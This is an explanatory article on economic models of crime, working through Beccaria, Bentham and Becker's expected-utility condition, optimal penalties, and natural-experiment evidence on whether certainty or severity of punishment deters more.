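# Economic models of crime and the evidence on certainty versus severity of punishment

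## The economic model of crime

The economic model of crime is a theory of why people break the law and how punishment changes their behaviour. It assumes that a person weighs the possible gain from an offence against the possible punishment, and commits the offence if the gain looks larger. Both the likelihood and the severity of punishment affect this decision, so a government can try to reduce crime by making punishment more likely, for instance by hiring police officers, or harsher, for instance by lengthening prison sentences. Which of the two prevents more crime is an old question, and it matters in practice because police officers and prison places both cost money.

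Criminologists call the probability that an offence leads to punishment certainty, the size of the penalty for those punished severity, and the speed with which punishment follows the offence celerity. The usual reading of the research is that certainty deters crime most, followed by celerity and then severity. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) is a recent statement of this view. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, went further in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), calling the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment.

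### Beccaria and Bentham

Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), before there was research on the question, that certain punishment prevents crime better than severe punishment does. He reasoned that people fear even a small punishment they cannot escape, while the hope of escape weakens their fear of a large one, and that each offender who gets away strengthens this hope. He also argued that a punishment need only outweigh the benefit the offender expects from the crime, taking into account the certainty of punishment and the loss of the crime's proceeds. He called anything harsher superfluous and tyrannical.

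Beccaria also thought that excessive punishment does harm. A person who already faces a terrible penalty has a reason to commit further crimes to avoid it. In his view, overly cruel laws end in repeal or impunity, so making punishment more severe may make it less certain. He wanted punishment to come quickly, because the shorter the gap between crime and punishment, the more firmly people associate the two, until the thought of the gain brings the penalty to mind.

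The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham agreed that punishment should be proportionate, but complained in *The Rationale of Punishment* that the maxim was "more oracular than instructive" without rules for applying it. He gave thirteen rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the first of which is that the value of the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. Value depends on certainty and timing as well as size. The profit of a crime is usually more certain than the punishment and arrives sooner, so the punishment must be larger to compensate, and its size must increase as it becomes less certain or more distant.

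Bentham's example is counterfeiting coin, where the chance of detection is very small and the act suggests a habit. If coiners escape nine times out of ten, the penalty for the tenth offence has to outweigh the profit of all ten. Here Bentham is more willing than Beccaria to let severity substitute for certainty, at least in theory. In a footnote to the chapter, *Of the Proportion between Punishments and Offences*, he makes two points that carry over directly into the modern theory. Profit includes any advantage or pleasure, not only money, and the expectation of punishment restrains people, even if it doesn't match the true risk.

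### Becker's offence condition

The American economist Gary Becker turned this reasoning into algebra in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), which he described as a resurrection and modernisation of Beccaria's and Bentham's approach. His main question was what level of enforcement by the state would minimise the total loss to society, given that both crime and fighting it are costly (Fleury 2019, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*). To answer it, he needed a rule for how offenders respond to enforcement.

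His rule is that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is the economist's measure of how much a person values an outcome, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an offence there are two outcomes, punishment and escape, so a person offends when

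pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y) > U₀

where

- p is the probability of conviction for the offence;
- Y is the income from the offence, which Becker takes to include "psychic" income such as excitement or revenge as well as money;
- f is the punishment, expressed as the sum of money that would hurt the person equally;
- U is the function that turns an amount of money into utility for this particular person;
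- U₀ is the utility of the best alternative, usually a lawful one.

Becker measures a punishment, f, in money, so a fine needs no conversion. For a prison sentence, he adds up the prisoner's forgone earnings and the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption, discounting later years. A two-year sentence therefore has a larger f for someone who could have earned a good wage outside. The formula has no separate symbol for celerity, the speed of punishment, so a delayed penalty can enter only as a smaller f.

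In this formula, raising p lowers the expected utility of the offence at the rate U(Y) − U(Y − f), the difference in utility between escaping punishment and being punished. Raising f lowers it at the rate pU′(Y − f), where U′ is the utility of one more unit of money. Becker therefore expects either change to reduce offending. A bigger penalty has little effect when p is close to zero, as does more detection when f is close to zero.

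### A worked example

Becker traced his interest in crime to a parking decision. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he recalled driving to Columbia University, late for a student's oral examination, and having to choose between a parking lot and an illegal spot on the street. He weighed the likelihood of a ticket, the size of the fine and the price of the lot, then parked on the street and did not get a ticket.

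He gave no figures, so suppose that the lot costs $20, the fine is $80, and one illegally parked car in five gets a ticket. The gain Y is the $20 saved, f is $80 and p is 0.2. Paying for the lot is the lawful alternative and counts as zero. Suppose too that the driver is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average outcome, so that utility is simply money. Parking illegally is then worth

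0.2 × (20 − 80) + 0.8 × 20 = −12 + 16 = 4 dollars on average,

and he parks on the street. There is a quicker way to the same answer. The expected sanction is the probability of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty, here 0.2 × $80 = $16, and it is smaller than the $20 gain. The break-even point is where the two are equal. With an $80 fine the driver is indifferent when the chance of a ticket is 25%, and with a 20% chance he is indifferent when the fine is $100.

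| | Chance of a ticket | Fine | Expected sanction | Average result of parking illegally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $80 | $16 | +$4 |
| Chance doubled | 40% | $80 | $32 | −$12 |
| Fine doubled | 20% | $160 | $32 | −$12 |
| Chance doubled, fine halved | 40% | $40 | $16 | +$4 |

Doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect on this driver as doubling the fine, and either one makes him use the parking lot. The last row shows what Becker calls a "compensated" change, in which the probability rises and the penalty falls by the same percentage, so the expected sanction does not change. A risk-neutral person does not react to this, but people who like or dislike risk do. Becker used this difference to interpret the belief, common among people with judicial experience, that certainty deters more than severity.

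The decision to offend depends on the lawful alternative as well as the sanction. If the lot were closer to the examination room and the shorter walk were worth $5 to the driver, he would pay for the lot even with the same fine and patrols, because $5 is more than the $4 he expects to gain by parking on the street. Becker likewise concluded that a rise in the income available from legal work reduces the incentive to offend.

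*The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (2009), by the economist Steven Durlauf and the criminologist Daniel Nagin, derives a crime rate from individual decisions. People differ in their gains, fears and alternatives, and the crime rate is the share of people for whom the offence is worth committing. A change in p or f alters the behaviour only of people it pushes past their break-even point. Doubling the parking fine to $160 makes no difference to a driver who saves $50 by using the street, or to one who would have paid for the lot anyway. The effect of a policy therefore depends on how many people are close to their break-even point, which cannot be derived from the theory.

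### The chain behind p

The probability of punishment, p, is one number in the formula, but it depends on several people's decisions. The police have to catch the offender, a prosecutor has to bring a charge, a court has to convict, and a judge has to impose a penalty. Multiplying the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the step before it, gives p.

Suppose that the police catch 20% of offenders, prosecutors charge half of those, courts convict 80% of the people charged, and judges impose a real penalty on half of the people convicted. Then

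p = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04,

so an offence leads to punishment 4% of the time, although none of the four figures looks that low by itself. The product can never exceed its smallest factor. With the police catching one offender in five, flawless prosecutors and courts could raise p to 20% and no further. One weak link also undoes good work elsewhere: if prosecutors charged only one arrested person in ten, p would drop to 0.8%. In the formula it makes no difference which link improves, since doubling any of them doubles p.

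In practice, arrest may well deter crime even when it does not lead to conviction. Becker measured p as convictions divided by offences, but he noted that one could add the costs of arrests, detentions and trials that do not end in conviction. Someone who spends a night in a cell and is then released has still lost a night's freedom, and perhaps a job.

Researchers who report that certainty deters crime have nearly always studied the chance of being caught. The usual claim is that the certainty of punishment deters. Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence* and concluded that it better supports the certainty of apprehension. Durlauf and Nagin put the police first for a similar reason, since there can be no conviction without detection and arrest. There is much less evidence on whether convicting a larger share of arrested people would have the same effect.

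### Deterrence, incapacitation and elasticity

Punishment can reduce crime through deterrence, when people refrain from crime because they fear punishment, or through incapacitation, when offenders cannot commit crimes because they are in custody. Becker noted in passing that switching from fines to imprisonment would reduce offences, at least for a time, simply because people cannot commit them while in prison. Deterrence can influence people who are never imprisoned, and if it works well the state needs few prison cells. Incapacitation lasts only as long as the state keeps paying to hold the offender.

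Deterrence can also be divided by whom it affects. General deterrence is the effect of the threat of punishment on everyone who might offend, and specific deterrence is the effect of a punishment on the later conduct of the person who received it. Beccaria cared mostly about general deterrence, and wanted punishments that made the greatest impression on others with the least pain to the offender. Becker's condition also describes general deterrence. It can include specific deterrence only if the experience of punishment changes one of its terms, and such changes can make further crime more or less likely. Time in prison may make someone fear the penalty more, but it may also make honest work harder to find, which lowers U₀.

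Economists use elasticities to compare the effects of different policies. The elasticity of offences with respect to the probability of punishment is the percentage change in offences that follows a 1% rise in that probability, and the elasticity with respect to severity is defined in the same way. If the first is −0.5 and the second −0.1, a 10% rise in the probability of punishment cuts offences by 5%, and a 10% rise in severity cuts them by 1%. Saying that certainty deters more than severity means that the first elasticity is larger in absolute size.

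Many published elasticities measure how crime varies with the number of prisoners per head, not with the certainty or severity of punishment. Durlauf and Nagin discuss six American studies of this kind, with estimates from about zero to −0.4. The legal scholar John Donohue, who reviewed those studies, finds values between −0.15 and −0.20 the most plausible. On the largest estimate, 10% more prisoners would go with 4% fewer crimes. But such a figure combines deterrence with incapacitation. The prison population also depends on the chance of punishment, the length of sentences and the amount of crime, so a state may have few prisoners because it seldom catches anyone or because few people offend. Durlauf and Nagin conclude that these studies are of little use for choosing between policing and longer sentences.

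### What the model assumes about offenders

Few burglars calculate the expected value of a break-in, but Becker wrote that his approach assumes neither perfect knowledge nor "lightning-fast calculation". He argued that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because they have a different kind of motivation. Bentham had gone further in answering the objection that offenders do not calculate. He wrote that all men calculate, some less exactly than others, and he did not exclude even madmen, since few he had observed were without fear of the strait waistcoat.

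Beccaria doubted that punishment does much to deter great crimes directly. He thought that people mostly commit them in a fit of passion and see the punishment as remote and improbable, so he hoped to prevent them by deterring small crimes. Becker replied to that kind of doubt with early estimates for seven serious felonies, in which murder and rape were not clearly less responsive to punishment than robbery and burglary. Those estimates settle little, since they come from early comparisons between American states that Durlauf and Nagin regard as seriously flawed. One problem is that errors in counting crimes can by themselves make certainty of punishment look effective.

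According to Durlauf and Nagin, every model of this family must treat crime as a choice. Other assumptions can vary. The p in the formula can be the offender's own estimate of the risk, however wrong, and the offender can care far more about tonight than about next year. This flexibility answers many objections, but if a theorist may adjust beliefs and tastes after seeing what people did, the assumption of choice rules out very little. The versions worth testing fix beliefs and tastes in advance and so make definite predictions about certainty and severity.

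Becker's model of offending includes influences other than sanctions. He wrote the number of offences a person commits as a function O(p, f, u), where u represents all other influences. These include the income available from lawful and unlawful work, the frequency of nuisance arrests and the person's willingness to commit an illegal act. If education, for example, made people more law-abiding, he expected offences to fall even with p and f unchanged. In his Nobel lecture, Becker said that moral and ethical considerations keep many people from committing crimes that would be profitable and carry no danger of detection. He added that police and jails would be unnecessary if such attitudes always prevailed.

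A low crime rate therefore does not prove that punishment works, because a large share of the population may be obeying the law for reasons included in u. Bentham recognized that forces other than the law, such as moral disapproval, often give it powerful help, but that nobody can dispense them in exact amounts, as a court does with punishment. He advised legislators to set penalties as if no such help would come.

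## What theory predicts about raising the probability or the penalty

Doubling the chance of a ticket deters a risk-neutral driver as much as doubling the fine. Becker showed that doubling the chance works better on people who like risk, while doubling the fine works better on people who dislike it.

### Compensated changes

A risk-averse person values each extra dollar less than the one before, so their utility function is concave, meaning it flattens as money increases. A risk-preferring person values each extra dollar more than the one before, so their function is convex. A risk-neutral person's function is a straight line.

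The derivation compares the effects of two small changes on Becker's expected utility of an offence.

1. Raise p by 1% of its value. The expected utility of the offence falls by 0.01 × p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)].
2. Raise f by 1% of its value. The expected utility falls by about 0.01 × pfU′(Y − f).
3. Divide both results by 0.01 × pf. The change in probability has the larger effect if

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f).

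The left side is the average value of the dollars the fine takes. The right side is the value of a dollar to the offender after paying the fine. A risk-averse person values a dollar more when they have less money, so the right side is larger and the penalty matters more than the probability. For a risk-preferring person the reverse is true, and the probability matters more. A risk-neutral person values every dollar the same, so the two sides are equal.

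As an example, suppose that a fraud leaves a person with $4,900 if nobody detects it, that the chance of a fine is 10%, and that the fine is $2,400. Let the risk-averse person's utility be the square root of money and the risk-preferring person's utility be its square. For the risk-averse person the fraud is worth

0.1 × √2,500 + 0.9 × √4,900 = 5 + 63 = 68,

which is the utility of having $4,624 for sure. The table gives this sure sum for each type of person, so a lower figure means more deterrence.

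| | Chance of a fine | Fine | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-preferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $2,400 | $4,624 | $4,660 | $4,715 |
| Chance doubled | 20% | $2,400 | $4,356 | $4,420 | $4,523 |
| Fine doubled | 10% | $4,800 | $4,096 | $4,420 | $4,649 |

Doubling the chance and doubling the fine both give an expected sanction of $480, so replacing one with the other is a compensated change. A risk-averse person who could have $4,200 lawfully would still commit the fraud if the chance doubled, but not if the fine doubled. A risk-preferring person who could have $4,600 lawfully would be deterred by doubling the chance but not by doubling the fine.

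Becker applied this result to a common view among people with judicial experience, citing Lord Shawness's 1965 remark that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment". According to Becker, none of the prominent theories of crime helped explain why this should be so. In his own model it can be true only if offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face, and he accepted that conclusion. He added that the early estimates for seven felonies, though flawed, usually found a larger effect for probability than for punishment.

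Becker argued that whether crime pays depends on offenders' attitudes toward risk. People who like risk accept a lower average income for risky work, so risk-preferring offenders earn less from crime, at the margin, than they could in safer legal jobs. Crime may therefore fail to pay even where the police are inefficient.

Becker infers offenders' attitude to risk from how they respond to punishment, which assumes that expected utility correctly describes their choices. If people discount distant years in prison or misjudge small probabilities, certainty can deter them more than severity even if they don't like risk.

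In their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) call a person risk-preferring over prison terms if the harm from a sentence rises less than in proportion to its length. Such a person need not enjoy risk. They suggest that harm might rise this way because much of the stigma may come from being jailed at all, the first years may be especially brutalising, and people discount later years. Suppose that a first year in prison is as bad for someone as losing $10,000 and a second year as bad as losing another $6,000. The expected harm is then equivalent to losing $1,600 for a 10% chance of two years and $2,000 for a 20% chance of one year, though the expected time in prison is the same.

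In their version of Becker's model, Durlauf and Nagin assume the opposite, that each additional year hurts more than the last. Long and unlikely sentences then deter more than short and likely ones. The model therefore doesn't show whether certainty or severity deters more in general until someone establishes how the pain of a sentence grows with its length.

### The case for rare detection and high penalties

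To find the best level of enforcement, Becker wrote the total loss to society from crime as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

where

- O is the number of offences;
- D is the harm they do, less the offenders' gains;
- C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders;
- b is the cost to society of each dollar's worth of punishment an offender suffers.

For fines, b is about zero, because the money goes from the offender to everyone else and only collection costs are lost. For prison, b is greater than one, because the prisoner suffers and the public also pays for guards and buildings.

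In the mid-1960s, American spending on police and courts for seven major felonies averaged about $500 per reported offence and $2,000 per arrest. If offenders are risk-neutral, a government can save some of this money by halving the probability p and doubling the penalty f, without changing the number of offences, the harm they do or the total amount of punishment. The same argument applies again at the new values, so Becker concluded that the loss is smallest when p is close to zero and f is high enough to keep pf at the right level. The case is stronger if offenders are risk-averse, because each such change also reduces crime.

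He thought this explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely while catching few of them. He argued that the saving on police is obvious and the costs are not, so there is constant political pressure to spend little on enforcement and make up for it with harsh sentences.

In Polinsky and Shavell's modern version, the fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. If the fine is below that limit, the state can raise it and cut spending on detection so that the expected fine stays the same. Behaviour does not change and the state saves money, so the best fine is the largest possible one. GJLE's *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment* (2018) gives an example in which a crime does harm of 100 and the largest possible sanction is 2,000. A 5% probability of punishment makes the expected sanction equal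 to the harm. The best probability is below 5%, because at 5% the people on the verge of offending would gain about as much as they would harm others. Letting a few of them offend does almost no net harm and saves money on enforcement.

Becker's optimum is different if offenders prefer risk. Halving p and doubling f then increases crime, and the added harm and punishment offset the saving on police, so the loss is smallest at some intermediate values of p and f. Becker showed that where punishment itself adds to society's loss, the best values lie in the range where offenders respond more to p than to f. Raising p requires police and court spending that raising f does not, so at the optimum a 1% rise in p must prevent more crime than a 1% rise in f. Otherwise the government could save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more. Even if certainty deters more than severity, the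 government may therefore already be choosing well, so the difference is not by itself a reason to hire more police.

Actual enforcement matches the prescription of low probabilities more closely than the prescription of high penalties. Polinsky and Shavell cite 1990s American figures that put the likelihood of arrest at 13.8% for burglary and 16.5% for arson, and tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns. But the usual civil penalty for underpaying tax was only 20% of the shortfall, so a dollar of unpaid tax cost the taxpayer about two cents on average. They argue that governments could double many fines and spend much less on enforcement without reducing deterrence. The objections to going much further concern offenders' ability to pay, their choice between crimes, the behaviour of courts and the treatment of innocent people.

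### Limited wealth and dislike of risk

A court cannot collect more than an offender owns. In the example with harm of $100, an offender who has $500 instead of $2,000 needs to face a 20% chance of a fine instead of 5%. If detection at that rate is too expensive, fines alone will deter too little, and the state may have to add prison. Polinsky and Shavell recommend using the largest fine the offender can pay before adding prison, because prison costs the public money. They think the limit on fines explains why the law punishes theft and robbery with prison, since these crimes do a lot of harm, offenders often escape, and those caught are usually poor. In one government survey, almost half of American jail inmates reported incomes below $600 in the month before their arrest.

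People also differ in wealth, so a penalty that ruins one offender may hardly trouble another. Friedman (1981) concluded that for many crimes the efficient punishment, measured in dollars, should vary with the offender's income. He found it harder than he had expected to determine whether the rich should pay higher or lower fines.

Polinsky and Shavell explain that risk aversion can weaken the case for extreme fines, even though high penalties frighten risk-averse people more. Some people will still offend, and bearing the risk of a ruinous fine reduces their welfare. For the risk-averse person in the fraud example, a 20% chance of a $2,400 fine is exactly as bad as a 6.7% chance of a $4,800 fine. The first brings in $480 per offence on average and the second only $320. The offender is no better off under the second because the greater risk offsets the lower average fine, and taxpayers have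 to make up the $160 difference. If this loss exceeds what the lower probability saves on detection, a lower fine and a higher probability are better.

The conclusion is reversed for prison because a shorter expected sentence saves public money, while lower expected fines reduce revenue. Polinsky and Shavell therefore find that the longest possible sentence is best if offenders are risk-neutral or risk-averse over prison terms. Shorter sentences may be better if offenders are risk-preferring, because keeping deterrence constant with rarer, longer sentences then requires more total prison time.

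### Marginal deterrence

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), the economist George Stigler accepted that raising punishments costs little. He noted that execution is cheaper than long imprisonment, and that taking all of an offender's property may cost hardly more than collecting a moderate fine. But he objected that severe penalties for minor crimes weaken the incentive to avoid worse ones, a worry Beccaria also had. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000, and someone who faces execution for a minor assault has nothing more to lose by committing murder. Stigler called the additional deterrence against a worse crime marginal deterrence.

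Expected penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the crime, so only the most serious crimes can carry the maximum penalty. Stigler gave another reason to pay special attention to large crimes. If each offence has a probability p of conviction, someone who offends n times is convicted at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 5% chance per offence, someone who offends twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one conviction. The police also learn an offender's habits after each arrest. A criminal who understands this has a strong incentive to commit few crimes, each for a very large sum.

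The state can achieve marginal deterrence through either the probability or the penalty. It can punish kidnappers more if they kill the victim, or put more detectives on those cases. But lighter penalties for minor crimes make those crimes more attractive to people who would otherwise have committed none, and Polinsky and Shavell ask when the lighter penalties are justified.

Suppose someone can drop litter, which does $30 of harm, or dump a load of rubble, which does $300. A patrol detects either act with the same probability, and the largest possible fine is $2,000. If the probability is 15%, the maximum fine gives an expected sanction of $300 for dumping, and a fine of $200 gives an expected sanction of $30 for littering. Lowering the probability to save money and raising the litter fine to compensate would lead more people to dump rubble, because the fine for dumping is already at its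 limit. This problem, which Polinsky and Shavell call general enforcement, is enough to justify moderate fines for minor offences even if nobody chooses between the two acts.

If people choose between littering and dumping rubble, the fine for littering should be below $200. The state saves money by setting p a little below 15%, so some people dump rubble even though they gain less than the harm they cause. A slightly lower litter fine persuades some of them to litter instead. It also brings in some new litterers, but they gain roughly as much as the harm they do, so a small cut in the fine causes almost no net loss from their littering.

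### Courts that convict less often

So far p and f have been separate choices. The economist James Andreoni argued in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) that they cannot be separate if courts convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. Juries want to be surer of a verdict that will have terrible consequences, so the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Suppose that juries convict 60% of defendants if the fine is $1,000 but only 25% if it is $2,000. Doubling the fine then weakens the threat, because the average fine per defendant falls from $600 to $500. This happens whenever the lower conviction rate reduces the expected fine by more than the higher penalty increases it. Andreoni concluded that maximum penalties for every offence may encourage crime, and that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

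Beccaria suspected that cruel laws lead to impunity, and Becker allowed for this too. Becker noted that English law once made less serious crimes punishable by death but that courts seldom imposed the penalty. If convictions become more expensive to obtain as the penalty rises, he wrote, a moderate penalty can be best even if offenders are risk-averse. GJLE points out that a court can also convict the defendant of a lesser crime instead of acquitting, which lowers f without lowering the conviction rate.

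In *How to Be Reasonable* (2016), a post on the blog The Big Questions, an economist uses a deliberately simple model to work out how jurors ought to respond to harsher punishment. The model starts from an ordinary citizen who might become a victim of crime or might be wrongly convicted. The standard of proof that best balances these two risks becomes laxer as the punishment becomes harsher. The author called the model too simple to produce usable numbers. Andreoni's argument against extreme penalties depends on what jurors actually do, so even if the model is right, it weakens that argument only if real jurors follow it.

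Potential offenders can also lower p. Polinsky and Shavell mention that higher sanctions may induce people to try harder to avoid detection, so part of the response to a harsher penalty may be concealment rather than less crime.

### Punishing the innocent

Enforcement can fail by clearing a guilty person or by convicting an innocent one. It is easy to see why mistaken acquittals weaken deterrence. Mistaken convictions do so as well, because a person decides whether to offend by comparing the sanction for offending with the sanction for obeying the law. Stigler made this point briefly, and Polinsky and Shavell put it in a formula. If ε_A is the probability of mistaken acquittal and ε_C the probability of mistaken conviction, for someone the police have checked, a risk-neutral person with gain g offends if

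g > (1 − ε_A − ε_C)pf.

Suppose the police stop 10% of drivers and breath-test them, the fine for drunk driving is $1,000, and the test clears 20% of drunk drivers and wrongly convicts 10% of sober ones. The expected fine is $80 for a drunk driver and $10 for a sober one. Staying sober reduces the expected fine by only $70, compared with $100 if the test were perfect.

Errors like these don't rule out extreme penalties if people are risk-neutral. If the police stop 1% of drivers and the fine is $10,000, the drunk driver still expects to pay $80 and the sober one $10, and policing costs much less. But a sober driver who used to have a 1% chance of wrongly losing $1,000 now has a 0.1% chance of wrongly losing $10,000, which risk-averse people consider worse. Because there are usually many more law-abiding people than offenders, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that sparing them this risk can justify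 a much lower fine.

Block and Sidak, in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, applied the argument to price fixing. They reject threatening price fixers with exorbitant penalties that have a minimal chance of being imposed, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake competitive or efficient behaviour for collusion. The chance of a mistake may also make firms too careful. When a regulator measures compliance imprecisely, a firm that only just meets the standard may fail the inspection, and Polinsky and Shavell report that under fairly general conditions firms will exceed the standard to protect themselves.

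The state can reduce false convictions by spending more on courts or by raising the standard of proof, although a higher standard presumably lets more guilty people go. If false convictions are costly, the best penalty may not rise smoothly with harm. In the model in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen 1995), the best penalty and the best level of care by the court can both jump at a certain level of harm.

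### Lower penalties for people who report themselves

A government can keep a high penalty for offenders it catches and offer a small, certain penalty to those who come forward. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the basic theory in 1994, and Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it with a fine of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection. An offender who doesn't report faces an expected fine of $100. If the fine for self-reporting is $99, a risk-neutral offender will report, and the expected fine for committing the offense falls by only $1.

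Such a scheme saves money, since the authorities no longer have to find out who was responsible. It also removes the risk of a large fine, which benefits risk-averse offenders. Sometimes it limits the damage too, for instance when a firm reports a toxic leak early enough for it to be contained. The savings can be small, though. For example, a police officer watching for speeding drivers has to be there whether or not some of them confess.

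The $99 figure holds only if the offender is risk-neutral. In the fraud example, with a 10% chance of a $4,800 fine, a risk-neutral person will report for any certain penalty below $480. The risk-averse person will pay up to $804, and the risk-preferring person at most $251. If Becker was right that offenders prefer risk, the discount for reporting has to be much larger than the expected fine suggests. A government that offered everyone a $250 penalty would persuade all three to report, but it would also roughly halve the expected sanction for a risk-neutral person considering the fraud.

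## Natural experiments that changed the chance of being caught

Economic theory doesn't determine how much crime falls when offenders face a higher chance of being caught, so researchers have to measure it. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which that chance changed for reasons unrelated to crime. For example, a terrorist attack may lead a government to post guards on certain streets, or a budget cut may remove a third of a state's traffic police. Ordinary statistics on police and crime are much easier to get but can be badly misleading.

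### Why simple comparisons mislead

Draca, Machin and Witt (2008), in *Panic on the Streets of London*, compared the 42 police force areas of England and Wales in 2005–06 and found that an area with 10% more officers per head had about 8% more crime. The likely explanation is that governments hire more officers where crime is high, which can completely hide the effect of police on crime. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, cite a 1988 survey by Samuel Cameron in which 18 of 22 papers found either more crime where there were more police or no relationship.

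Crime can also change the chance of punishment. If burglaries double while the number of detectives and prison places stays the same, a smaller share of burglars will go to prison. Someone comparing the figures before and after might conclude that the lower chance of prison caused the increase in burglaries. This mistake makes deterrence look stronger than it is, whereas the mistake about police numbers makes it look weaker.

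Errors in counting crime cause a different problem. Early researchers measured certainty as prison admissions divided by recorded crimes, and the crime rate as recorded crimes divided by population. Because recorded crimes are the denominator of the first measure and the numerator of the second, any error in the count pushes the two in opposite directions.

Suppose two states each have 100,000 people, 1,000 burglaries and 100 burglars sent to prison. The police record 800 burglaries in one state and 500 in the other, so the chance of prison appears to be 12.5% in the first and 20% in the second. The second state seems to punish burglars more reliably and to have less burglary, although the two differ only in how many burglaries the police record. The usual statistical method, which compares the logarithms of the crime rate and the chance of prison, would give an elasticity of −1 even if punishment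 had no effect.

The best-known early study, published by the economist Isaac Ehrlich in 1973, has both problems. It compared crime rates across American states, measuring certainty by prison admissions per reported crime and severity by the median time prisoners served. Durlauf and Nagin report that studies of this type consistently found less crime where certainty was higher, but generally no systematic link between crime and severity. The counting error could produce this pattern by itself, because recorded crime is used to calculate certainty but not time served.

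Ehrlich tried to separate cause from effect with two-stage least squares, a method that uses outside factors to isolate the variation in punishment that crime did not cause. The method works only if those factors have no direct effect on crime. Durlauf and Nagin find the choices of factors in this literature implausible. Some researchers assumed, for instance, that the share of males aged 14 to 24 in the population affects punishment but not crime.

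Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, reports that Vandaele corrected errors in Ehrlich's data in 1978 and more or less confirmed the results. Entorf also reports that Brier and Fienberg concluded in 1980 that the model was too simple and the findings too unreliable to support a conclusion either way. Vandaele's replication does little to answer their criticism, because even with corrected figures, recorded crimes are used to calculate both the crime rate and the chance of punishment.

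Later surveys show that estimates depend heavily on researchers' choices. Entorf cites a review of 700 studies in which the typical estimate was strongly significant when researchers measured certainty by convictions per reported crime, but only borderline significant when they used the share of crimes solved by the police. An older survey put the median elasticity of crime with respect to the probability of punishment at about −0.7. Natural experiments usually give an elasticity of about −0.3, but with respect to police rather than the probability of punishment, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

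### The two roles of police

Nagin, Solow and Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, distinguish two ways police prevent crime. An officer standing outside a shop acts as a sentinel, whose presence persuades a would-be robber not to try. An officer who looks for the robber after a robbery acts as an apprehension agent. An arrest comes too late to prevent that robbery, but it may deter the robber or others from committing more.

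In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which patrols can do little to prevent, changed less.

A police guard raises p, the probability of punishment in Becker's model, and can also remove the opportunity to steal. Becker's offender keeps the gain Y even when he is punished, but a thief whom an officer interrupts gets nothing, so a thief who expects to be interrupted might leave a car alone even if the punishment were trivial. A study of police guards therefore measures the combined effect of lost opportunity and more certain punishment.

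Nagin and colleagues use a simple model to show why the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve by arrest, is a poor measure of certainty. An offender accepts any target for which the risk of arrest is below

p* = (G − C − K) / (sS)

where

- G is the gain from the crime;
- C is its cost apart from punishment, such as shame or a victim who fights back;
- K is the smallest profit that makes the crime worthwhile;
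- s is the chance of punishment after an arrest;
- S is the cost of the punishment to the offender.

If a robbery brings $500, C and K are $50 each, s is one half and S is $2,000, the robber will accept a risk of arrest of up to 400/1,000, or 40%.

They assume that risky targets are more common than safe ones, partly because owners protect anything valuable. In their illustration, 6.4% of all targets carry a risk below 40%, and offenders rob every one of them. The average risk among these targets is 30%, so the police solve 30% of crimes. If officers then guard the targets with a risk between 30% and 40% so well that offenders give up on them, only 2.7% of targets remain attractive, and crime falls by more than half. The clearance rate also falls, to 22.5%, because the remaining crimes are the hardest to solve.

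A researcher who measured certainty by the clearance rate would see certainty and crime fall together, and might conclude that policing had failed. Police can also make more arrests without preventing any crime, for example if a patrol raises the risk of arrest at a target from 20% to 30% but the target is still worth robbing. These percentages depend on a distribution that nobody has measured, but the argument holds as long as offenders choose the safer targets.

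The two roles also depend on each other. If the police rarely caught anyone who ignored a sentinel, offenders would soon stop taking sentinels seriously.

### Guards in Buenos Aires

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, killing 85 people. A week later the Argentine government ordered 24-hour police protection for more than 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions. Because the guards were assigned in response to the threat of terrorism rather than local crime, Di Tella and Schargrodsky could use them to estimate the effect of police on ordinary crime.

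The researchers collected police records of car thefts from April to December 1994 in three neighbourhoods with 876 blocks, 37 of which contained a guarded building. Police records are a good measure of car theft because victims usually report it, partly to claim on their insurance. According to an official survey, 87% of car thefts in the city were reported to the police, compared with 29% of all crimes. The researchers compared the change in thefts on guarded blocks with the change on blocks more than two blocks away. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent differences between blocks and of changes common to all of them.

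Guards reduced thefts by 0.081 a month per block, or 75% relative to the average of 0.108 on distant blocks after July. Thefts did not fall significantly one or two blocks from a guarded building over the whole period, but they did fall on adjacent blocks in August. The researchers speculate that thieves needed time to realise that the guards had to stay at their posts. If so, the thieves were responding to the risk they perceived, and their estimate of it became more accurate with experience.

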